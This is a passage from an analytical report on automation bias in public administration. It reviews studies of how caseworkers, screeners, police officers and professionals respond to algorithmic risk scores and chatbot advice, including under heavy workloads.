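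Some of this influence was reasonable, since all four supervisors and some screeners used the score as extra information in cases they were unsure about. One screener tended to follow it more when "in a hurry", which fits the model's third row. The staff also weren't necessarily right when they disagreed with the score. They were mostly judging whether a child was safe now, while the tool was predicting what might happen over two years, so a high score and a reassuring phone call could both be accurate.

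The interviews by Kawakami and colleagues show that people can comply with a tool they distrust. The study covered thirteen people in one office and did not count how many decisions went against a screener's judgement, so it cannot show how common such deference is. In the wider literature, Zerilli and colleagues also found that officials sometimes used algorithms they doubted and ignored others they trusted.

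### A similar worry about a Dutch benefits tool

Avola is a Dutch program that applies the rules of social assistance to an applicant's details and advises a caseworker on whether the person qualifies. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied its use in a Dutch city whose name they changed. The city's public register of algorithms emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. At a workshop, a legal adviser from a civil society organisation objected that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. For example, they might be short of time, or they might have to write a report whenever they departed from Avola's advice, so that quality-assurance staff could check whether the departure was justified.

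This would be the written justification from the fourth row of the table, applied to a benefit decision. But nobody observed it; De Troya and colleagues used it as a scenario to work out how the human check might fail. Their eight participants were municipal staff responsible for the software or its governance, ombudsman staff and members of civil society organisations. None of them was a caseworker, so the study does not show whether Avola's users feel this pressure or how often they disagree with the software.

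Other records of Avola suggest that it is easier to check than the Allegheny score. *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, an entry in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register about Rotterdam's version, says that Avola produces a report on how it applied the law and which data were decisive. The caseworker may depart from its advice. In the model, a report like that reduces T, because the reviewer can go straight to the facts that mattered.

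The same entry also says, less helpfully, that only incorrect information can cause Avola to give wrong advice. The Leiden region repeats this claim in the Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*, updated in January 2026. A caseworker who believes it will check the applicant's details but not the rules. Yet misread rules are a known hazard of such systems. In the Dutch student-grant system, for example, a court rejected the designers' interpretation of travel expenses.

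Caseworkers in the city that de Troya and colleagues studied would also have no figures to rely on, because the city's impact assessment did not track error rates. According to the assessment, errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

### How to tell which explanation is right

Workload is a poor way to distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict more deference when caseloads rise. A reviewer with more to do has less attention for each output, and the time for each check is also harder to spare. Surveys of trust do not settle the matter either, because how much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they use it.

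In a better test, the agency would ask reviewers for a confidential judgement on a sample of cases and compare it with their official decisions. A reviewer who privately spots the error but officially accepts the output is responding to pressure or to the burden of overriding it. A reviewer who reads a file that contradicts the software and still repeats its mistake in private has a problem of attention, trust or skill. If the reviewer never opened the file, the agency learns little from the private judgement and would need to find out whether the reviewer would have opened it with more time.

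Another option is to plant errors that are visible on the first screen and can be corrected with one click, with no form to fill in or explanation to write. Checking then takes almost no effort, so the incentive model predicts that reviewers will catch nearly all of the errors. If they keep missing them, inattention is the more likely cause. Skitka's experiment came fairly close to this because the gauges were always in view, but even a glance at a gauge took the students' eyes off the moving target.

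An agency could also keep workloads the same and vary the paperwork. For a random half of cases, reviewers would write two lines of reasons whether they accepted the output or changed it. For the other half, they would fill in a form only when they overrode the output. More overrides in the first group would suggest that the extra paperwork had been discouraging reviewers from disagreeing, but would not quite prove it, because having to give reasons may also make people check more carefully. Zerilli and colleagues report that accountability seems to counteract some of the effects of automation bias, and either explanation could account for that.

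The two causes can also reinforce each other. A reviewer who skips checks for two years for lack of time may lose the ability to do them well. When the agency then provides the time, little may change at first, and managers could wrongly conclude that lack of time was never the problem.

### Why the remedies differ

Telling people to be careful usually doesn't work. In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students through similar flights, some alone and some in pairs. She told some to verify every instruction from the aid, and for half of them the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, nor did having a second person watch. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped a little. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but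 they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider research that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

Practice without the software looks like a more promising way to prevent complacency. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have shown that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent it. Bainbridge likewise suggested a short period of manual control in each shift to maintain skills. In a benefit office, reviewers could decide a small share of claims before seeing the software's decision. That would also give the agency independent judgements to compare with the software's output. Planting more errors to keep reviewers alert is riskier, since Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer that seems to fail more often.

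None of this would have done much for the supervisor who already thought the score was too high. Reviewers in that position need enough time to check, less paperwork when they disagree, and some sign that their corrections count. In the model, giving reviewers extra work when they miss errors could also help. Suppose the 30-minute justification stays, but supervisors return enough missed errors that each miss adds an average of 30 minutes to the reviewer's work. The two 30-minute burdens cancel out, a check is worth 12 minutes again, and the reviewer goes back to checking.

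A measure aimed at one cause of deference can make the other worse. Allegheny's designers wanted the written explanation to make supervisors think, but it also made overriding the software harder. Sweden makes some overrides harder still by requiring a committee to approve them. Such hurdles may be worthwhile if most overrides are mistakes, but an agency that uses them can't treat a low override rate as proof that its reviewers agree with the software.

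## Do experiments show officials over-trusting algorithms?

Researchers can rarely tell from a benefit office's log why an official agreed with the software. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers control the software's advice and can give other participants the same advice from a different source, or no advice at all. The results are mixed. Dutch officials who saw a low score beside a good written report mostly followed the report. American caseworkers working only from memory often accepted a chatbot's wrong answers.

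### A low score and a good report

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three online experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, a table gave a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would teach. The assessments were positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

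The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, and the one with the negative written assessment never got the 4. Anyone who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher therefore had to ignore a warning sign, since a colleague had a worse written assessment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted it as automation bias if more people did this when an algorithm produced the score.

The first two experiments, in early 2020, used members of the public, who can serve on such boards in the Netherlands. The third, in February 2021, used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

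| Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed the score when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens are small enough to be due to chance. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. In all three experiments, most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment.

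Even these low percentages may overstate the score's influence. In the first experiment, 11.2% of the algorithm group dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst assessment. Some participants probably answered carelessly or had reasons of their own.

The experiment's task has no right answer, so it can't show whether participants judged well. If a score is 95% accurate, it might be sensible to trust it over a few lines from a personnel officer. The comparison also counts someone as unbiased if they obey any official-looking number, regardless of who produced it. Few participants did that here, but a claimant would be no better off with an official who defers to every such number than with one who defers only to algorithms.

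The contrary evidence was in the same table, so checking took almost no effort. Few participants deferred, as we would expect if reviewers defer because checking takes effort. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest another reason their results differ from those in aviation and medicine. People in those fields have long worked with reliable automation, while many of the participants knew little about algorithms in government or knew about one that had gone badly wrong.

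### When the advice fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype or prior belief. The second experiment tested for this by varying the teachers' names. Half the participants saw the lowest-scoring teacher with the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background, while the other half saw typical Dutch names for all three teachers. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

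This evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes the effect's direction in advance. Among participants who had clearly read the task properly, the gap narrowed to 9.5% versus 7% and was no longer significant even in that test.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that using an algorithm made discrimination worse. They had expected it to, because a neutral-looking number might help people justify acting on a prejudice. A Moroccan name raised dismissals from 6.2% to 12.9% when consultants produced the score, but only from 10.6% to 11.6% when an algorithm did. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that algorithms reduce prejudice either.

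Civil servants did the opposite of the citizens, dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher less often when she had the Moroccan name (5%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%). Their experiment took place just after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm.

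Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. It may also explain why officials distrusted the algorithm, since those who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms followed it about as often as they followed the consultants. But the civil servants belonged to a survey panel with links to the government, and some may have wanted to appear unprejudiced. Nobody ran the same test on civil servants before the scandal, so it is hard to tell whether they had become more alert to discrimination or wanted to appear unprejudiced. It is also unclear how long any extra alertness would last.

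### Advice that confirms a professional's judgement

A prior belief can also come from experience. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. The researchers knew from interviews which place officers would normally choose. For the robbery, this was the place near the motorway, because cash-machine robbers usually escape in fast cars.

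Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. When no explanation was given, advice that matched normal police judgement averaged 5.26 and advice that went against it averaged 4.73. Officers were also more likely to follow advice they trusted. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only what confirms their own view, but this overstates the result, because even advice that went against police judgement averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

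If officials judge advice this way, they will tend to catch errors that look odd and miss those that look familiar. A fraud flag on a claimant whom the reviewer already finds suspicious would then get the least scrutiny. Officials might also reject good advice that seems wrong to them. The experiment can't show which problem matters more, because the suspects were imaginary and nobody could check whether the advice about where they had gone was right.

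Half the recommendations came with a reason, such as the robbers' habit of using the motorway, but this had no significant effect on trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested written, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired officers and lay people. The combined explanations raised the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, which is arguably worse than having no effect.

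The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on hiring and lending rather than welfare. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant did well at a task, such as adding up numbers or repaying money.

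Some participants decided alone, some had advice from a "generic" AI, and some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The generic AI used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI clearly favored an applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results.

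The advice still changed whom participants chose. Those without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no clear gender preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The Commission's summaries stress different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the first might think a biased system does little harm because people seldom follow it.

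Gaudeul and colleagues also report that participants followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched their preferences. This is weak evidence of selective adherence, because someone who ignored the AI would also agree with it more often in that case. A better test is whether participants' preferences affected their decisions more when an AI could support those preferences. The effect was about the same with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

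Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment deferred to the software much more than the Dutch school boards did. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the recommendations to help them choose. The Dutch school boards may have resisted the score because they had a written report that contradicted it.

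### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Caseworkers may have even less information for judging an answer when they ask a chatbot about a rule they don't know well. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the main American food-assistance benefit, but do not decide claims.

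Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules, based on mistakes that auditors often find in real cases. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21. The wrong suggestions came from real language models, and experts helped pick the most plausible ones.

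The table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how often a chatbot would have to be right for caseworkers to do better with it than without it.

| Questions | Caseworkers' accuracy with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With an incorrect suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
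|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Caseworkers shown a wrong suggestion scored slightly below the 20% to 25% they would have got by guessing. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where caseworkers got three-quarters of answers right without help and fewer than a third right with a wrong suggestion. Those figures are rough because there were only four easy questions.

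On an easy question, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and an incorrect one lowers it by about 45. The chatbot therefore has to be right more than four times as often as it is wrong to avoid lowering their accuracy overall. On a hard question, it helps even if it is usually wrong, because caseworkers' accuracy without it was already low. This calculation assumes that caseworkers respond to each suggestion the same way regardless of the chatbot's overall accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues found that this was roughly true, since caseworkers did not follow the better chatbots significantly more often. The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85% of the questions correctly. If it is that accurate on easy questions, it would raise caseworkers' accuracy on them by only about two points.

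Across all 45 questions, average accuracy rose from 49% without suggestions to 70% with them. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised accuracy to 57%. But caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues consider this the bigger problem if chatbots keep improving.

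The same caseworkers could trust the chatbot too much and too little because they couldn't tell when it was right. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Telling them to be more sceptical might therefore have led them to answer more easy questions correctly but fewer hard ones.

The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so the experiment didn't test whether people bother to check suggestions. A caseworker in an office could open the policy manual if there was time. Participants spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 without one, so they did not slow down to examine the advice. More than a third also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, though Gosciak and colleagues think this inattention may be fairly realistic for busy caseworkers. Nobody received wrong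 suggestions from a colleague, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the chatbot more than they would have trusted a person.

### A prediction that changed who got meetings

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner 2026) analyses a field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where the caseworkers had real jobseekers and real supervisors. The sample was 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and the 86 caseworkers who dealt with them. After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker and estimated how long the person would be out of work. An algorithm also made a prediction, which the caseworker saw in a randomly chosen half of cases.

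The employment service wanted to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early, and official guidance recommended fewer meetings for people who could easily find work. But caseworkers gave extra attention to jobseekers who were predicted to find work soon. When the algorithm predicted 90 days of unemployment or less, showing caseworkers the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within 30 days by about six percentage points. There was no such increase for jobseekers with longer predictions.

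Jobseekers who were predicted to have a short spell of unemployment were about seven percentage points more likely to find work within three months if their caseworker had seen the prediction. After 12 months, there was no clear sign that they had gained more than other jobseekers. Their later earnings were not lower as a result.

The algorithm predicted very poorly. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. Caseworkers therefore changed their behaviour in response to a number less informative than their own opinion. Their opinions seem to have changed only modestly, although the researchers measured this about three months later and for only 37% of cases.

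Arni and Körtner attribute the change to reputation and blame. Supervisors in the Swiss system monitor how quickly people return to work and discuss performance with caseworkers. Without a prediction, a caseworker can say that a slow case was a hard one. That excuse is less convincing if the algorithm predicted a short spell of unemployment, so the caseworker works harder to avoid missing the target, whereas a long prediction reduces the pressure.

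Their model includes a formula for the least effort that avoids blame:

**e = 1 − (k × p) ÷ b**

Here p is the number of days the algorithm predicts, b is the number the caseworker expects without extra effort, and k is how much leeway supervisors allow. Effort, e, is the share by which the caseworker has to shorten the spell. Suppose supervisors allow no leeway, so k is 1, and the caseworker expects 100 days. If the algorithm predicts 80 days, the caseworker has to shorten the spell by 20%. If it predicts 150, no extra effort is needed. But if the caseworker expects 300 days and the algorithm predicts 50, the caseworker would have to shorten the spell by 83%, and may decide the target is hopeless and not try.

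Extra effort should therefore be greatest when the caseworker and the algorithm both predict a short spell. The estimates fit this. When both predicted 90 days or less, seeing the algorithm's prediction raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. When the algorithm predicted a short spell but the caseworker predicted 91 to 180 days, seeing the prediction made no difference. Caseworkers may have taken some of the extra time from jobseekers for whom both predicted 91 to 180 days, whose chance of an early meeting fell by seven percentage points.

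When caseworkers did not see the algorithm's prediction, they held no more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. This counts against the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases because these improve their results, but it does not prove the explanation about blame. Varying whether supervisors could see the predictions would have tested the blame explanation directly, but the experiment did not do this. Caseworkers might also have taken a prediction of short unemployment as a sign that one more meeting would be enough to get someone into a job, and Arni and Körtner had no data on such beliefs.

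The caseworkers were unenthusiastic about the system, and early on most refused to fill in the questionnaire until supervisors made it more or less compulsory. An override rate would not have captured their later behaviour, because the prediction came with no recommendation to accept or reject.

### What short experiments leave out

The survey experiments removed most of the reasons a reviewer might have for deferring. Participants had no backlog, no form to fill in when they disagreed and no supervisor to answer to. The Dutch researchers also showed every participant conflicting evidence, whereas a reviewer in a benefit office may open dozens of files before finding any. These experiments can reasonably test whether people blindly trust algorithms, but not whether they stop checking because it takes too much time or effort. Some experiments add time pressure, but it lasts only as long as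 the experiment, whereas a backlog carries over from one day to the next.

Repeated exposure may matter even more. The school-board participants made one decision and the police officers at most three. The caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 45 questions but did not learn which suggestions had been wrong. None of them had worked for months with software that was nearly always right, the situation in which attention is most likely to lapse. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could become more common as officials gain experience of systems that perform well. It could also become less common if officials learn which kinds of case the software gets wrong.

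Field experiments avoid some of these problems, but they are rare. Two examples are the Fribourg experiment and a randomised trial in child protection in Colorado. The Fribourg experiment ran for months with real supervisors, but its algorithm was so poor that the results reveal little about how people respond to a good one.

All of these experiments also gave participants advice, so none tested whether officials would miss a problem that the software had not flagged, as the students in Skitka's experiment often did.

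## Does a heavier workload make deference worse?

The evidence that a heavier workload makes deference worse is mixed. A reviewer with sixty claims to clear in a day will probably check each one less carefully than a reviewer with six, and so seems likely to accept more of the software's mistakes. Psychologists theorize that time pressure uses up attention, so people rely on whatever advice is in front of them, and experiments partly support this. But at an American child-protection hotline, officials seem to have departed from the software's score more often when the agency was busiest.

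The question is hard to answer partly because "workload" covers different pressures, which may not all push a reviewer towards agreeing with the software. A deadline limits the time for one decision. With a backlog, every extra minute on one case delays another, as in the incentive model. When there are too few colleagues to carry out the decisions, a reviewer has a reason to send them less work, whatever the software recommends.

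### Experiments against the clock

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022), in *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, had people recommend jokes to a queue of simulated customers. The instructions in Snyder and colleagues' online appendix explain the task. Participants saw how a customer had rated four jokes, then picked one of eight others for that customer. They could decide for themselves or press a button that revealed the algorithm's choice and selected it. In the high-load version, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, over five rounds of five minutes. Participants earned more for jokes that customers liked and for keeping waits short. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

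Participants used the algorithm very little, although relying on it improved their results. They used it more under high load than under low load, and this difference grew during the session. In the published version, *Algorithm Reliance* (2026), people with the better of two algorithms made better recommendations than people with none, while those with the worse one did slightly worse than people with none. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, a study of the child-protection hotline, cites another result from the 2022 research: people under high load also got better at telling a good algorithm from a poor one, which would mean that they used advice more without becoming more gullible.

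Feedback may explain this. After each customer, participants saw what they had just earned. Busy participants served more customers, so they had more chances to learn how good the algorithm was. Snyder and colleagues give this as the reason the effect of load grew over time. A benefit reviewer who handles twice as many claims does not learn twice as much about the software's errors, because claimants rarely report an error right away. Participants in the joke task also had little to check, since the algorithm used the same four ratings they could see and there was no file that might contradict it.

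In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by following a set of rules. The task had right answers, and anyone who worked through the rules could catch a wrong recommendation, which makes it closer to checking a benefit calculation. Some participants saw the AI's advice before they answered, and others gave a first answer and then saw it. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure overrelied on the AI more often when its advice came first than under the other arrangements. People without time pressure showed no such difference.

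An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. People changed their behaviour when they first encountered the timer, and that behaviour stayed much the same after it disappeared. If benefit offices work like this, reviewers might not resume the checks they dropped during a backlog once it clears. A twenty-minute experiment on a fictional task about alien medicine is weak evidence for that prediction, but the possibility matters to any agency that expects extra staff to solve the problem at once.

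Professionals may behave differently from people solving puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. Their time was limited for half the images. They relied on the AI significantly more when time was limited, but in both cases they still gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates than to the AI's.

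In about 7% of the estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. These switches were no more frequent under the time limit, although the resulting estimates were further from the truth. With 28 people estimating 20 images each, 7% is only about 39 errors out of 560 estimates, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. The AI also improved accuracy overall and made up for some of the harm that time pressure did to unaided estimates, so an expert in a hurry may have had good reason to rely on it. In the earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review, some studies found more reliance under time pressure and others found less.

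### The hotline study

The hotline study concerns officials making decisions about real families. It exists as two working papers: Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, and a later version without the authors' names. Neither names the county, which is in the northeastern United States. But two of the authors work for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, and the later version cites Allegheny's documentation as the agency's own. The hotline is almost certainly the one where Kawakami and colleagues interviewed screeners.

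The records run from January 2017 to November 2022. On an average day, 14 screeners took 42 reports, about three each. The analysis leaves out reports that state law requires staff to investigate. The researchers counted a decision as a departure from the software if staff investigated a family that scored below 15 out of 20, or turned away a family that scored 15 or higher. By this measure, the final decision departed from the score 36% of the time.

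The main regression uses 40,647 reports to relate departures to the number of open cases across the whole agency, holding constant the score, the type of allegation, the family's details, the date and the individual screener. The paper reports a U-shape, with departures most common when the caseload was low or high. Staff also sent fewer families for investigation as the caseload rose. The paper concludes that staff accepted more low-scoring families for investigation when the agency had room and turned away more high-scoring ones when it was full.

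They regard this as people and software complementing each other, because the score doesn't account for how many investigators are free. This is consistent with a case Kawakami and colleagues saw, in which a supervisor turned away a family with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. However, the time saved looks small. When the number of open investigations rose by 10%, each investigation took a little under 1% longer, and that estimate is only weakly significant.

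In the study, departures from the score did not become rarer as the caseload rose, which seems to contradict the theory that a heavy workload makes officials defer. But the study counts departures, and staff can depart from a score without thinking about it.

### Turning families away without checking the score

In an invented example, 100 families come to a hotline and 50 score 15 or more. The agency can investigate 70 families in a quiet period, 50 in a normal one and 30 in a busy one. Staff in one office combine the score with their own judgement, while staff in another take the families with the highest scores until the investigators have no more room.

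| Period | Families investigated | Departures when staff also use their own judgement | Departures when staff take the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 70 | 30 (25 low scores let in, 5 high scores turned away) | 20 (all low scores let in) |
| Normal | 50 | 24 (12 of each) | 0 |
| Busy | 30 | 30 (5 low scores let in, 25 high scores turned away) | 20 (all high scores turned away) |

In both offices, departures from the cut-off form a U-shape when plotted against workload. Staff in the second office trust the software's scores and ranking completely, but they still depart from the cut-off in a fifth of cases whenever the agency is unusually quiet or busy. A U-shape therefore cannot show that officials under pressure were checking the software. They may have been, but the same pattern would appear if they had stopped checking.

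The real hotline also had no rule that families scoring 15 or more should be investigated. Investigation was mandatory only for scores above 17 where a child was 16 or under, and a low-risk protocol encouraged staff to turn away families with a score of 11 or less and no child under 12. For everyone else, the screener saw a score with no recommendation. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the score as one part of a "holistic consideration of risk" that always leaves screeners their discretion. If a family with a toddler scored 13 and the supervisor chose to investigate, the study counted this as a departure from the software's advice even though the software had given none, so the 36% is not an override rate.

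The line at 15 is also the median score in the records, which makes disagreement around it hard to interpret. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. Someone who investigates a family with a score of 14 may have found the score uninformative rather than rejected it.

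Even the rise in departures at high caseloads is uncertain. The regression's estimate for the part that depends on caseload is:

**−0.128 × L + 0.0003 × L²**

L is the number of open cases divided by ten. The expression is lowest, and departures are least common, when L is 0.128 ÷ (2 × 0.0003), or about 213, which means 2,130 open cases. The agency never had more than 2,129. The authors rounded 0.0003 to one significant figure, so the true value could be between 0.00025 and 0.00035, which would put the bottom of the U between about 1,830 and 2,560 cases. If it were near the upper end of that range, departures would have kept falling as the agency got busier, as the deference theory predicts. The published figures don't rule this out, though the authors may have done so with their unrounded ones.

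### Whose workload?

The number of open cases is an odd measure of pressure on a reviewer. Caseworkers elsewhere in the agency handle those cases, while screeners and their supervisors handle incoming reports. A supervisor could therefore have a quiet morning in a month when the caseworkers were overwhelmed.

The number of reports coming in each day is a closer measure of the reviewers' own workload, but the two versions of the study differ on its effect. Tang and colleagues also found a U-shape for reports per screener. Their coefficients put the lowest point at about 2.4 reports a day, and an increase from there to four raised the odds of a departure by roughly 10%. The later version found no relation between departures and the day's total of reports, but it tested only for a linear relation, which can miss a U-shape. The definitions of a departure also differed: Tang and colleagues used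 two thresholds, with a middle band in which either decision was acceptable. Both versions are drafts, and they conflict on whether families with an open case are much more or much less likely to be investigated.

Other things may have changed along with the caseload. A publicised death could bring a flood of reports, most of them less serious than usual, as the authors point out. The records also cover the pandemic. Staff turnover may matter too, since *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers stayed closer to the scores than colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Overwork might increase deference indirectly, by driving out the people most willing to disagree. The hotline study compares each screener with himself or herself, so a change of screeners should not distort it much, but it does not do the same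 for supervisors, who make the final decision.

The researchers had the data for a better test, because they know which children the county removed from home within 90 days of a decision not to investigate. They report an overall missed-case rate of 2.28% but do not compare busy periods with quiet ones. If missed cases rose sharply when supervisors turned away more high-scoring families, that would suggest the supervisors were saving capacity in a way that harmed children.

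In another county, supervisors can lose their colleagues' second opinion on busy days. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes screening teams made up of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers. Each team has one hour for up to four reports, or 15 minutes each. If it runs out of time on a less busy day, a later team can take the remaining reports. On a busy day, the supervisor decides them alone, without colleagues who might remember the family or think the score looks wrong.

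Haim and Vaithianathan did not test whether those solitary decisions followed the score more closely. They studied the effect of software that could display the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. The score had modest effects, mainly on low-risk reports, and these faded over time. In the joke experiment, by contrast, people relied on the algorithm more as the session went on. Hotline staff may not find out for months, if ever, whether a score was right, so they had less chance to learn that they could trust it.

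A tight schedule does not always lead to deference. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with child-protection teams that had only minutes for each decision. The teams consulted a risk score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available, but they did not follow it mechanically, and hospital admissions for children's injuries fell by 21%. The score seems to have saved them some of the work of researching a family's history, which left more time to discuss the new allegation. However, the trial varied access to the score, not the workload, so the teams might have done even better with an hour for each family.

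### Benefit offices

Very little research, even from 2025 and 2026, links caseloads or time targets to the quality of review in benefit offices. De Troya and colleagues come closest, reporting the legal adviser's untested worry about time pressure on caseworkers who use the Dutch tool Avola. They also suggest that caseworkers may trust Avola because they think it "simply 'implements the law'", and that belief would cause deference even when the workload is light.

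An agency could test the effect of workload without much new equipment, because it already decides how many cases each reviewer gets. It could vary that number at random from month to month and plant the same kinds of error in light and heavy months. It would correct the errors before they reached a claimant. Some reviewers should start with a heavy month and others with a light one, in case habits formed under pressure persist, as they did among the people treating aliens. The agency would also need to record whether reviewers opened the file.

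### Which versions of the claim survive

Reasonable evidence supports the narrowest claim, that people with a short deadline give more weight to advice they see before making up their own minds. It is less certain that a deadline makes people accept wrong advice more often. The alien experiment suggests it does, but the pathologists showed no such increase.

There is no good evidence for the much broader claim that officials agree with software more whenever their agency is busy. The hotline study does not refute it either, because it measured other people's caseloads and a recommendation the researchers had constructed. None of this research followed reviewers through a year of backlog, which is what people who worry about benefit offices usually have in mind.

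Reviewers under pressure may instead drift towards whichever outcome creates the least work for themselves or for colleagues they want to protect, which fits more of the evidence. In the joke experiment, that outcome was accepting the algorithm's choice by pressing a button, while at the hotline it was turning a family away, even one with a high score. This would also explain why studies of workload find more agreement with software in some places and less in others.

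In a benefit office, the effect of a heavier workload on deference would depend on which decision takes less work. Suppose the software flags Dana's request for an advance, and the caseworker can refuse it with one click but must write a justification to pay it. A backlog would push the caseworker towards refusing. If refusing instead required a detailed letter and paying took one click, the same backlog would push the caseworker towards paying. The agency might count the payment as an override of the software, even if nobody had opened Dana's file.

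## How often do caseworkers overrule the system?

Caseworkers who sorted unemployed people in Polish job centres changed the software's result about once in every 170 cases. Child-welfare teams in Colorado decided first, then looked at the software's score and hardly ever changed their minds. Both findings are easy to misread. A caseworker who never overrules the software may be missing its mistakes, but the software may also be very good, or the caseworker may get the result they want by choosing what to type in.

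### Poland's three profiles

Poland introduced its system in 2014. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government scrapped it in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which personal data the system used. Officials called it profiling, but the software only added up points and did not predict anything from past cases.

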